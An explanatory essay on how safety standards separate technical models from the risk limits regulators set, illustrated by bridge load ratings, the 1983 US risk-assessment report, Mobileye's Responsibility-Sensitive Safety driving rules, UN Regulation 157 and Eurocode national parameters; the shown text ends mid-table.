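# Separating Technical Safety Models from the Risk Limits That Regulators Set

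## What does it mean to separate a safety model from its risk limits?

Many safety standards have two layers. The technical layer is a formula, a test method or an argument that turns facts about a system and its setting into a statement about its safety. The second layer is a few numbers that set how cautious the result must be. A legislature or a regulator often picks those numbers, regardless of who wrote the formula. Building codes and vehicle rules work this way in many places. Researchers and officials now ask whether rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) could too.

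### A weight limit on a bridge

In the United States, the owner of a road bridge has to inspect it, work out how much weight it can carry, and put up a sign if that is less than the law allows on the road. *Bridge Load Rating and Posting* (2018), a Federal Highway Administration guide for local officials, describes a case in which an inspector finds that one member of a county truss bridge has lost 15 percent of its cross-section to corrosion. The county manager hires an engineer and tells her that farmers cross at harvest time with tractors and loaded grain carts, often weighing more than 40 tons, which the county permits. The engineer models that load and gets a "rating factor" of 0.85, where 1 would mean just enough capacity. Ordinary trucks can keep using the bridge as before. The manager then gets a legal order from a magistrate, gives the sheriff a copy and orders a sign.

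That sign depends on four separate things. Somebody has to decide which harm counts, in this case an overload that damages the structure or brings it down. Predicting that harm takes a model and measurements to put into it, such as the 15 percent and the weight of the carts. Finally, somebody has to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

The model is short. Of the 43 states in the National Academies' *Methods of Evaluation of Weight Limits for Bridges and Culverts*, a survey from 2014, 39 use a method that rests on this formula:

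RF = (C − A₁D) / (A₂L(1 + I))

C is the load the bridge can bear, D is the weight of the bridge itself, L is the weight of the truck, and I is an allowance for the jolt of a moving vehicle. The corrosion affects C. Engineers multiply the weights by the load factors A₁ and A₂ to leave a margin. Raising A₂ lowers the rating factor even if the steel hasn't changed.

None of this yet fixes the number on the sign. Engineers work out two ratings for a bridge: the inventory rating, which is the load it can carry safely on a regular basis, and the operating rating, which is the most that anyone should allow on it. The FHWA guide has an example of a county bridge that rates 38 tons for a semi-trailer truck at the inventory level and 64 tons at the operating level. States differ over which to post. By the National Academies count, 22 post at the operating rating, five at the inventory rating, and twelve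 somewhere in between or by some other rule. The remaining four use an equation from AASHTO, the association of state highway officials:

limit = (W / 0.7) × (RF − 0.3)

W is the weight of the vehicle used in the calculation. The limit equals W when the rating factor is 1 and falls to zero when it is 0.3. For a 40-ton grain cart with a rating factor of 0.85, the equation gives a limit of about 31 tons, while posting at the rating itself would give 34. The corrosion and the cart are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the posting rule. States may also consider the length of the detour, which doesn't affect the strength of a truss but does affect how much a restriction burdens people.

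### The terms

Safety engineers usually use *risk* to mean the probability of a harm together with its severity, as does ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety in standards. ISO 31000, a standard for organisations of every kind, defines risk much more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that this definition includes opportunities as well as harms. The narrower sense is the useful one here.

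A *safety model* is a formula, test method or argument, such as the rating-factor equation, that turns facts about a system and its setting into a statement about its safety. A *risk parameter* is a number in the model that sets how cautious the result is. A₂ is a risk parameter, but C isn't because it represents a fact about the bridge, though that fact may be poorly known.

A *threshold* is a value, fixed in advance, beyond which somebody refuses a system, restricts it or demands more safeguards. For example, American bridge owners must close a bridge if it rates below 3 tons for any vehicle. A *risk threshold* is defined by the likelihood and severity of a harm. Most frontier AI developers currently set *capability thresholds* instead, which use something an AI model can do as a proxy for risk.

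*Risk assessment* means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. *Risk management* means deciding what to do about it, including whether to accept it. ISO 31000 uses "risk management" more broadly, for the whole process including estimation, and Ziosi and colleagues follow that usage. The narrower meaning comes from an American committee of the early 1980s, whose members wanted a separate term for each job.

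### A number inside the model, or a limit on what comes out

An authority that wants more caution can set a parameter inside the model. Suppose a rule requires an automated car to keep enough clear road ahead to stop, and bases that distance on an assumed braking rate. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres, and one that brakes at 6 needs 75. An official who writes 6 into the rule instead of 8 adds 19 metres to the required clear road without stating how many crashes are tolerable.

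The authority can also cap the model's output without prescribing how the model works. American aviation guidance, which Ziosi and colleagues cite, limits the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

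For the bridge, the two approaches have much the same effect. Ratings of 38 and 64 tons differ by a factor of about 1.7. If all of that difference comes from the load factor on the truck, a state that posts at the inventory rating in effect requires an operating rating factor of 1.7, while its neighbour requires only 1. The two approaches are rarely so close to equivalent. An official who fixes a braking rate settles one assumption without stating the overall level of risk, whereas a cap on the probability of failure states that level but leaves every assumption behind it to whoever does the calculation. An applicant can then meet the cap by choosing more favourable assumptions, so the official who sets it also needs some say over the method.

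### The 1983 report

The modern form of the distinction comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. In the 1970s, American agencies began to control many substances on often limited and indirect evidence, and their decisions on saccharin, formaldehyde, asbestos and others met bitter opposition. Congress asked for a study of whether to take the scientific work away from the regulators. A committee of the National Research Council, the operating arm of the US National Academies, responded with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983).

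The committee found two elements in a regulatory decision. Risk assessment uses the available facts to define the health effects of an exposure. Risk management weighs the policy options, and brings in engineering, economics and politics. The committee then divided assessment into four steps:

- hazard identification: does the chemical cause the illness?
- dose-response assessment: how does the chance of illness change with the dose?
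- exposure assessment: how much do people take in?
- risk characterization: how large is the resulting risk, and how uncertain is the estimate?

The lead recommendation in the National Academies chapter of recommendations was that agencies keep "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and choosing what to do about them. The committee did not recommend housing the two in separate institutions, and it rejected a proposal in a House bill, H.R. 638, to move assessment out of the regulatory agencies. Its survey of the agencies had found no clear evidence that policy influenced assessments less where the two staffs were separate. Separation also had drawbacks. Assessors need to know which options officials are considering so they can estimate exposure under each, and officials need to hear from assessors how uncertain the estimates are. An outside body would also be slower to deliver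 what a regulator needs.

The committee proposed three procedures instead of separation. Agencies would write up each important assessment before deciding whether to regulate. Independent scientists would review it, but the agency would not have to accept their conclusions. Assessors would follow uniform guidelines, set in advance, for handling gaps in their data.

Many people read the report more strictly than this. William Ruckelshaus, who made it a theme of his time running the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 1983 to 1985, held that assessment must rest "only" on scientific evidence and scientific consensus, as quoted in Regulation's *The Peril of Risk Assessment* (1991). Goble (1990) took the committee's scheme to present assessment as objective science that excludes social and political matters. D. Warner North, a member of the committee, objected in the National Research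 Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that its members had advocated a distinction, not a separation, and thought one could argue that practice had gone too far. In *Science and Decisions* (2009), a new National Research Council committee saw no reason to alter the four steps, but it wanted officials to lay out their options before the assessors begin, which brings the two activities closer together again.

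### Six roles

Assessment and management are coarse categories, and most real schemes involve more hands than two. It helps to split the work into six roles.

| Role | What it settles | On the county bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the harm | Which outcomes count | Highway engineers and lawmakers: damage and collapse from overload |
| Building the model | How facts become a statement about safety | AASHTO, with its equations, and the consulting engineer |
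| Measuring | The facts that go in | The inspector, and the county manager who knows about the grain carts |
| Setting the limit | The level that is acceptable | The state, when it chooses a posting level |
| Verifying | Whether the measuring and modelling were sound | Nobody in the guide's story, beyond the inspector's certification |
| Deciding | What happens to this particular system | The magistrate and the county manager |

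One person can hold several roles. The county manager supplied a measurement, hired the modeller and acted on the result, and nobody checked the engineer's work. That may be tolerable when the formula is old and the owner wants the bridge to stay up, but it is harder to accept when the party taking the measurement stands to profit from the result.

### Why separate them, and the main doubt

One reason for separation is legitimacy. People who answer to the public have a better claim than a consultant to decide how much danger drivers should accept to spare farmers a detour, because that is not an engineering question. The 1983 committee added that if economic or political concerns appear to shape the science, even if they don't, the assessment loses credibility and the decision may lose legitimacy. Belzer (2012), in *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits*,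 argues on more practical grounds that officials can't ensure a rule matches their intentions if they can't tell where the science in an analysis ends and the value judgments begin.

Separating the model from the limits also lets states reuse the same model. The surveyed states share a handful of rating methods but post limits at different levels. A state that wants to be more cautious can change its limit without new engineering, and its neighbours can still understand its ratings.

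Separation may also guard against motivated reasoning, in which people choose assumptions that give the answer they already want. The 1983 committee described how assessors could choose cautious options for the chemicals their agency wants to regulate and lenient ones for the rest. Setting a limit or guideline before the results are known makes this harder. The argument is plausible, but given what the committee's own survey found, there is little evidence that separate institutions provide this protection. Any protection probably comes more from making the choices early and writing them down than from dividing the work between institutions.

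The main doubt about this separation is that the model itself may contain value choices, which setting a separate limit doesn't remove. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether any measurement can avoid such choices. *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the opening chapter of the National Academies' 1983 report, lists 25 points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment where an assessor has to make a judgment, often among several scientifically plausible options. For example, the assessor must decide whether benign tumours should count as evidence of cancer, and whether to extrapolate from the best estimate or the upper confidence limit. The committee called the policy content of these choices "risk assessment policy" and accepted that nobody could remove it.

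One of its examples shows how much such a choice can matter. Scientists had used three standard curves to estimate the dose of a nitrosamine, a type of carcinogen, that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The answers were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion. Curves of this kind often fit the experimental data about equally well and diverge only at low doses, where no affordable experiment can decide between them. If a regulator sets the limit at one in a million but doesn't specify a curve, whoever picks the curve can change the permitted dose ninetyfold.

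The EPA now bases policy on this doubt. In 1985 it began keeping a central database of toxicity values, the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), and eventually a single research office produced the values for the whole agency. The process included outside peer review and public comment (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Directed a Shift Away from Using IRIS Values*, 2026). In April 2026 the agency's deputy administrator directed the offices that write the regulations to do this work themselves (Fotouhi, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, 2026). The reason given was that hazard and dose-response assessments contain "science policy judgments" about how large an uncertainty factor to apply, which population to protect, and what shape of curve to assume.

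Fotouhi's list of judgments is close to the committee's 1983 list, but the remedy is very different. The committee wanted uniform guidelines across the government, while Fotouhi wants each office to make the judgments that suit its own statute. The committee never asked for a separate assessment unit either, and its survey gives little reason to think that moving staff around would help or hurt much. But the change puts the choice of curve beside the people who want or oppose a rule, where the committee feared that assessors would bend their methods case by case.

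The memo's example is ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals rely on to sterilize equipment. The EPA estimated that the choice of curve and the use of an upper confidence limit made the IRIS value up to five times lower than it might have been. An official who based an emission limit on that value also adopted that reduction, and could correct for it or decide to keep it only if the assessors had recorded where it came from.

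## How can a driving rule be proved safe while its numbers stay open?

Engineers who want to keep one car from hitting another have an easier start than toxicologists, who must choose a curve that no affordable experiment can check, because the mechanics of braking are well established. In 2017, three researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, used those mechanics to write a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They proved that a car obeying the rules won't run into the car ahead, and left the key numbers for regulators to set.

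Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wanted a proof of safety because they considered it impractical to show safety through test driving. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. The researchers expected the public to demand that self-driving cars be a thousand times safer, which means one fatal accident in a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. Even a test of that length would provide weak evidence, because a car that averages one fatal accident in a billion hours has about a 37 percent chance of completing the test without one. The test would also have to start again after a change to even one line of the planning code.

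Mobileye based its rules on tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It reduced careful driving to five rules: don't hit someone from behind; don't cut in recklessly; right of way is given, not taken; be careful where you can't see far; and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, but they can't keep it out of every crash. On a busy motorway with a vehicle on each side, a car can do nothing if those vehicles close in. Mobileye had therefore decided which harm counts before any regulator chose a number.

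### The following distance, term by term

Take the first rule. A rear car travels at speed v behind a front car travelling at v_f, and the front car suddenly brakes at b_max until it stops. The rear car needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and in the worst case it is speeding up at a rate a during that time. Afterwards it brakes at b_min or harder. Four distances decide whether the cars touch:

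- vρ is how far the rear car goes during the response time at its original speed.
- ½aρ² is the extra ground it covers by speeding up.
- (v + aρ)²/2b_min is its braking distance. A car that brakes steadily at b from speed u stops in u²/2b, and by now this one is moving at v + aρ.
- v_f²/2b_max is the front car's braking distance, which works in the rear car's favour.

Add up the rear car's distances, subtract the front car's, and the result is the smallest safe gap, or zero if the sum is negative:

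d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max)

The formula compares the places where the two cars stop, though they could collide before that. The proof rules out an earlier collision, provided b_min is smaller than b_max. If the two cars reach the same speed, the front one is slower from then on, and the gap keeps shrinking until both stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, so the proof only has to check those two moments.

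The rest of the proof is by induction. When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Each dangerous period begins at exactly the minimum gap, so it ends without a collision, and the next one begins at the minimum gap again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a proof for cars driving in a line, carried out in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and motion.

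The proof holds whether ρ is 0.3 seconds or 3 seconds, provided that the front car brakes no harder than b_max and doesn't reverse, and that the rear car knows the gap and the speeds and can brake at b_min. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, also excludes the case in which a comet hits the front car and stops it instantly.

### What the numbers cost

Hasuo gives an example set of values from the literature: a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front one. With both cars at 30 metres per second, the terms are 9 + 0.09 + 117.05 − 56.25, or about 70 metres. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly that gap, one passes every 2.5 seconds, which makes 1,440 an hour in each lane. Changing one value at a time from that starting point gives very different roads:

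| Values | ρ (s) | b_min (m/s²) | b_max (m/s²) | Gap (m) | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasuo's example | 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 70 | 1,440 |
| Slower response | 1.0 | 4 | 8 | 103 | 1,000 |
| Harder braking by the rear car | 0.3 | 6 | 8 | 31 | 3,000 |
| Harder braking by the front car | 0.3 | 4 | 10 | 81 | 1,250 |
| Front car stops instantly | 0.3 | 4 | unlimited | 126 | 820 |

The capacities are idealized, since real lanes have trucks and real controllers keep some extra margin. But the same theorem applies to every row, even though the highest capacity is more than three times the lowest. The slower response adds 33 metres, of which 12 come from the pessimistic assumption that the car keeps accelerating until it responds to the brake lights ahead.

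Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted that a higher b_max covers more of what other drivers might do but makes driving extremely defensive. In the limit, a car has to treat everything in front of it as if it were already standing still. They concluded that regulators should set the values, because these define what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about everyone else. The values could differ between humans and machines, and between dry roads and ice. The argument is sound, although Mobileye had an obvious interest in a rule that limits its liability. Engineers can work out that an extra 33 metres of gap reduces traffic flow by 440 cars an hour, but whether to accept that is a public choice, like the farmers' detour.

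### A standard with blanks

The engineering association IEEE (2022) published a standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846-2022. It sets the form of the rule but not its decisive values, much as the European building codes leave many safety factors to each country. A 2025 amendment adds scenarios with lane changes and more types of road user.

IEEE's (2022) overview of the draft covers seven common situations, such as following another vehicle, passing a pedestrian near a crossing, and approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each one, the draft lists the quantities that a developer must bound. For following another vehicle, the developer must assume a maximum braking rate for the vehicle ahead, which is b_max in RSS. For passing a pedestrian near a crossing, the list includes the pedestrian's top speed. Every entry is a symbol marked "max" or "min", with no number given. A bound must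 cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate. The draft doesn't define a minimum credible rate, and it has no pass or fail criteria for a scenario.

Two developers could therefore choose very different bounds and both comply. The working group also reviewed 30 technical documents on how road users move. The pedestrian speeds it found range from an average of 1.5 metres per second on a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 for a running jaywalker, which is close to the fastest any sprinter has ever run. A car that assumes someone could run out at that maximum speed from behind every parked van will have to drive very slowly through town. The overview nevertheless presents IEEE 2846 as the only standard with a framework for acceptable risk, which is fair if it means that the standard provides the framework but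 not the limits.

According to the scope statement in IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard also excludes errors of perception and prediction, and compliance doesn't guarantee that the overall system is safe.

In April 2025, IEEE (2025) published a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, which is a recommended practice for choosing the open values. A developer first identifies which scenarios and road users are relevant where the car will operate. The developer then decides which assumptions apply and updates them as a situation unfolds. Finally, the developer tests candidate values by running the safety model and comparing its output with a performance target.

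That last step connects the two ways of setting a limit, inside the model and on its output. If someone has already stated how many conflicts or how much delay is tolerable, engineers can work backwards to a braking rate. The practice allows different kinds of target and does not specify which to use, so an authority still has to make that value judgement.

### A regulation with the numbers written in

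*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), by contrast, supplies the numbers. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h without continuous supervision by the driver. Such a system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision counts as preventable if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it. An annex describes that driver in two computer models, with all their values, as guidance for sorting scenarios into preventable and unpreventable ones.

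The first modelled driver notices a car cutting in once it has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²) within 0.6 seconds. The driver brakes only if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding.

The second modelled driver anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to it. Its core is close to the RSS formula, but without the acceleration terms and with a margin of 2 metres at standstill. The driver responds in 0.75 seconds and can brake at 4 m/s² comfortably or 6 m/s² at most, while the other car brakes at no more than 7 m/s². With both cars at 30 metres per second, these values give a "safe" distance of about 73 metres and an "unsafe" one of about 33. As the gap shrinks from the first distance to the second, the driver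 brakes increasingly hard, up to the comfortable limit. A separate check for imminent collisions can raise the braking to 6 m/s².

The regulation still leaves one number to each country. Above 60 km/h, the system must keep the minimum following distance that national traffic law requires. Up to 60 km/h, the regulation sets the distance itself, using a time gap that grows with speed from 1.0 to 1.6 seconds for cars. At 60 km/h this gives 26.7 metres, compared with 25 metres from RSS with Hasuo's values.

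When a rule fixes its numbers, a manufacturer and an approval authority can run the same simulation and get the same answer, but the numbers may be wrong. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both driver models on 38 real near-crashes from an American study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each one, another car had cut in sharply and the human had braked in time. They removed the human's braking from the reconstruction and let each model take over. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

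The first model reacted in 34 events. It braked later than the human in 27 of them, by a median of half a second over all 34, and it crashed in three. The second never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of 38 events, and once for a car still two lanes away. The humans in the sample do not appear to have been especially careful drivers, and two-thirds were under 35. An automated car could therefore match the regulation's first benchmark and still hit someone whom an ordinary young driver would have avoided. Three crashes are too many for a benchmark of competence, even though the sample is small and covers only cut-ins on American roads.

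The regulation gives no reasons for the first model's values, as Olleja and colleagues point out, though a Japanese industry document supplies some background. Better values would help only partly, because the formula itself is at fault. In all three crashes the other car moved sideways fast, and the modelled driver waits 1.15 seconds regardless of how fast the other car cuts in. An authority that writes a complete model into law takes responsibility for both its structure and how cautious it is, and must amend the law to fix either.

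Designing the test scenarios involves further choices. de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, replayed 1,663 manoeuvres from German motorways at ten different starting gaps each. They ran them as recorded and in simplified forms, including one like the regulation's, in which a car cutting in holds a constant speed and moves sideways at a steady rate. Simplifying the manoeuvres changed which runs failed, and the size of the change depended on the driver model and the pass criterion. The regulation gives no reason for describing the scenarios as it does.

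### Who has chosen values for RSS

No regulator appears to have adopted a full set of values for RSS, although its inventors asked for one in 2017. The closest equivalent is the second driver model in the United Nations regulation, which fixes a response time and three braking rates in a similar formula. But that model is meant for judging which crashes a human could have prevented, not for setting the gap an automated car should keep.

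Germany's rules for automated vehicles set a single value, allowing developers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². IEEE cited this as one of only two such assumptions in any regulation at the start of 2022. In the table above, raising the value from 8 to 10 m/s² requires 11 more metres of road and reduces traffic flow by about 190 cars an hour.

Otherwise the people who use RSS choose its values themselves. Mobileye and its parent Intel were running RSS in their test fleet by 2019, so they must have picked their own values. Academic groups also choose their own. *SafeCast* (2025), which describes a system for predicting the movements of other vehicles, uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways and infers acceleration and braking limits from recorded trajectories. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) lists other studies that calibrated RSS on German highway recordings and on data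 from volunteers' cars.

Calibration of this kind ties the numbers to real traffic, but it has two weaknesses. First, recordings of ordinary driving contain little of the emergency braking that b_max describes. The German motorway data that de Gelder and Op den Camp used, for example, contained no collisions or near-collisions. Second, many people follow too closely, so a value fitted to their habits makes tailgating the standard of care. A regulator can learn from data how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², but must still decide what frequency is acceptable.

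### Does the proof say anything about crashes?

A sceptic can object that a theorem with open parameters reveals almost nothing about how many people will get hurt. If b_min is set at 6 m/s² on a road where worn tyres manage only 4, the proof remains valid but the cars can still collide. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) explain the engineering behind this objection in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, and they are unlikely to be hostile to the rule, since Weast worked at Intel. Braking depends on tyres, slope, curvature, brake temperature and wear, and a car can't measure all of these even for itself. It has even less information about the car in front, whose owner may have fitted better brakes. Assuming the worst everywhere doesn't help either, because a single b_min low enough for ice, say 1 m/s², would increase the 70-metre gap to 421 metres in all weathers.

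They also found that the formula can fail when the rear car brakes better than the front one. Suppose a truck can brake at 6 m/s² and the car behind it at 9 m/s², with the other values as in Hasuo's example. The formula gives a safe gap of zero, because the car would stop well short of where the truck stops. But the car closes in by about 1.3 metres before its better brakes take effect, so at a gap of zero it hits the truck. The original proof avoids this by requiring b_min to be below b_max, and Koopman and colleagues supply an extended formula for the remaining cases. A regulator who picked each number separately, even on good evidence, could unknowingly choose a combination that the proof doesn't cover.

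In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) translated part of RSS into a formal logic of obligations and showed that a car can comply with those rules and still facilitate an accident. Changing the braking rate can't fix this problem, because it follows from how the rules define a car's duties.

Defenders of RSS can reply that the proof was never an estimate of risk. It replaces one hopeless question, how often this planning software will cause a crash, with several that people can investigate, such as how often drivers brake harder than b_max and how often the car fails to deliver b_min or misjudges the gap. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, value proofs partly because they record every assumption, so outsiders can challenge each one. A broken assumption also needn't cause a disaster. If the front car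 brakes at 10 m/s² when the rule allowed for 8, and the rear car has kept 70 metres, responds at the last moment and brakes at only 4, it hits the stopped car at about 34 km/h. The rear car may well avoid the crash by braking harder.

Koopman and colleagues propose a way to keep the proof without making the car drive everywhere as if the road were icy. They divide the operating conditions into small domains, such as dry and flat or wet and steep, each with its own strict limits. Within each domain, the proof holds outright. The only remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly recognized its domain, and engineers can try to estimate the probability that it has.

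The reply successfully defends the method but doesn't supply a crash rate. *Vision Zero*, by the inventors of RSS (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018), estimated that a driver-assistance version of RSS would eliminate about 99 percent of front-to-rear crashes, compared with 64 percent for existing emergency braking. The 64 percent figure comes from accident records, but the 99 percent figure rests mostly on the inventors' judgement that sensors, brakes and software would fail in fewer than one in a hundred dangerous situations.

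A regulator who wants to control the number of crashes must therefore also limit it directly. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) reports that the European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles does this with an accident rate per hour, and that it is difficult to prove that a system meets such a target. RSS could make this easier, because if the proof covers driving decisions, mainly sensing is left to validate statistically. The 2017 paper argues that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough for that, instead of a billion hours on the road. This saving depends on having separate sensing subsystems that rarely miss the same object at the same time, so most of it would be lost if fog blinded the camera and the laser scanner together.

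## How do building codes let each country choose its level of safety?

Europe's design standards for structures, the Eurocodes, contain common formulas and let each country set many of the safety factors in them. A regulator who sets a braking rate for automated cars doesn't learn from it how many crashes to expect, but structural engineers have a standard way to convert between safety factors and failure rates. Researchers have since calculated how likely a beam or column is to fail under these national choices, and the results vary a great deal.

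### Checking a beam

A beam holds as long as its resistance, the most it can carry, exceeds the load on it. An engineer knows neither exactly, since timber varies from plank to plank and nobody can predict the heaviest snow a roof will carry. Engineers therefore start the calculation from cautious figures called characteristic values. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) uses definitions in which only 5 percent of timber or concrete falls below its characteristic strength, and the heaviest snow load in any given year has a 2 percent chance of exceeding the characteristic snow load.

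The engineer then adds a margin by multiplying the loads and dividing the strength by partial safety factors. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002), the British edition of the first Eurocode, EN 1990, recommends 1.35 for permanent loads, such as the weight of the building, and 1.5 for variable loads, such as people, furniture, wind and snow. The check is

1.35 G + 1.5 Q ≤ R / γ

G, Q and R are the characteristic permanent load, variable load and resistance, and γ is a factor for the material, such as 1.0 for steel or 1.5 for concrete. If a floor beam has a permanent load of 60 and a variable load of 40, the left side is 81 + 60 = 141.

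EN 1990 also has a more lenient method, because the loads seldom all peak together. The engineer calculates the total load twice, first with the variable load reduced and then with the permanent load reduced, and designs for the larger total. For an ordinary floor the two totals are 123 and 129, so the beam can be about 9 percent weaker than under the single equation. A third method leaves the variable load out of the first calculation. That makes no difference to this beam, but in a heavy structure with a permanent load of 90 and a variable load of 10, it cuts the required strength by 11 percent compared with the single equation.

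### The reliability index

None of these factors is a probability. To get one, engineers treat the load S and the resistance R as random quantities. If both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and vary independently, the reliability index is

β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

where μ stands for a mean and σ for a standard deviation. The top line is the average margin between strength and load, and the bottom line is how much that margin varies. β therefore counts the standard deviations between the average margin and zero, where the structure fails. The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For other distributions, engineers calculate the probability first and convert it to β with the same relation, as JCSS's *Reliability* sets out. JCSS is the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international group of specialists.

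Suppose the mean load is 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and the strength has a standard deviation of 15. The margin then has a standard deviation of √(400 + 225) = 25, so a β of 3.8 requires a mean strength of 100 + 3.8 × 25 = 195. EN 1990 recommends a minimum β for each of three classes of structure, over a period of 50 years:

| Typical buildings | Minimum β | Probability of failure in 50 years | Mean strength needed |
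|---|---|---|---|
| Farm stores, greenhouses | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 | 182.5 |
| Homes, offices | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 | 195 |
| Grandstands, concert halls | 4.3 | 1 in 117,000 | 207.5 |

Each step up takes only 6 or 7 percent more strength but makes failure roughly seven to nine times less likely. Variability matters just as much. If the standard deviation of the load were 30 instead of 20, a mean strength of 195 would give a β of 2.8, or a failure probability of 1 in 430. Characteristic values offset part of this effect, because a more variable load has a higher characteristic value, so the beam must be stronger.

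EN 1990 also ties the amount of checking to the class. Designers of a greenhouse may check their own calculations, but a colleague should check the calculations for a house, and a separate organisation should check those for a concert hall. Under EN 1990, measures of this kind are normally preferable to adding a further 10 percent to the loads for the highest class.

The targets are open to dispute. In *Target Reliability*, JCSS proposes different ones, based on weighing the cost of extra material against the losses it prevents, much as Dutch planners have done for the height of dikes. For an ordinary office building, JCSS suggests a β of 4.2 over one year, or about 1 failure in 100,000. The one-year figure in EN 1990 is 4.7, which allows about a tenth as many failures. JCSS also lowers the target where safety is expensive, as it usually is when an owner has to strengthen an existing structure.

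### What each country may choose

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) writes the Eurocodes, but the level of safety "is, and remains, within the competence of the Member States", according to the European Commission. The Eurocodes therefore leave some choices to each country, called nationally determined parameters. Sousa, Dimova and colleagues (2019), in *State of harmonised use of the Eurocodes*, counted 1,506 of them in 58 parts. A country may have to choose a value or class, supply a value where the code gives only a symbol, provide local data such as a snow map, or pick one of several procedures. Its standards body publishes these choices in a national annex, with the agreement of the authorities. Designers use the annex of the country where the building will stand, so a Portuguese firm designing a school in Sweden uses Swedish values.

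Many of the parameters have a recommended value. The Commission's *Nationally Determined Parameters* quotes its 2003 recommendation, which asked countries to diverge from those values only where geography, geology, climate or "specific levels of protection" make that necessary. EU recommendations aren't binding, and "specific levels of protection" is broad enough to cover any government that wants more or less safety than its neighbours.

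Sousa and colleagues found that by November 2018, countries had accepted the recommended value in 73 percent of the cases they had reported, but in only 54 percent for EN 1990, which contains the basic safety factors. Lithuania and Slovenia accepted more than 90 percent of all recommended values, while Denmark, France and the United Kingdom accepted about half, most probably because they preferred their own design traditions.

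These parameters differ in kind. A snow map describes the climate, although someone must decide how rare a snowfall it should show. A load factor reflects how much caution a country wants. Other parameters remain only because engineers in different countries learned different methods, and the Commission wants fewer of these. A country may therefore depart from a recommended value because of its climate, its preferred level of caution or its customary methods, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

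The public cannot easily compare countries' choices. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, collects them in its *Eurocodes Nationally Determined Parameters (NDPs) Database*, but only Commission services, national authorities, standards bodies and the committees that write the codes have access.

### What the choices imply for a steel column

In *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*, Markova, Sousa and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre and the Czech Technical University calculated the safety that national choices produce in 20 countries. They took the values for 16 countries from the database and for the other four from their national annexes. They designed nine structural members, including a concrete beam, a steel column, a timber beam and a masonry wall, for nine uses ranging from homes to department stores. They then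 calculated β for each design, varying the share of the total load that came from people and contents and taking 40 percent as typical.

At that typical share, β ran from 2.9 to 6.8, which corresponds to failure probabilities from about 2 in 1,000 to 5 in a trillion. The lowest β is for a slab of steel and concrete in a Latvian church, theatre or cinema, and the highest is for a masonry wall in a British sports facility. Much of this gap comes from the structural member and the way the Eurocodes treat it, so it does not mean that British buildings are hundreds of millions of times safer than Latvian ones. The masonry wall met its target in almost every country and also under the recommended values, while the slab missed its target in many countries.

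Comparing the same member in the same use gives a fairer picture. These are some of the study's results for a steel column, as Sousa and colleagues report them:

| Values used | Home | Office | Concert or sports hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target β in EN 1990 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Recommended, single equation | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Recommended, paired equations | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Bulgaria | 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
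| Denmark | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Croatia | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
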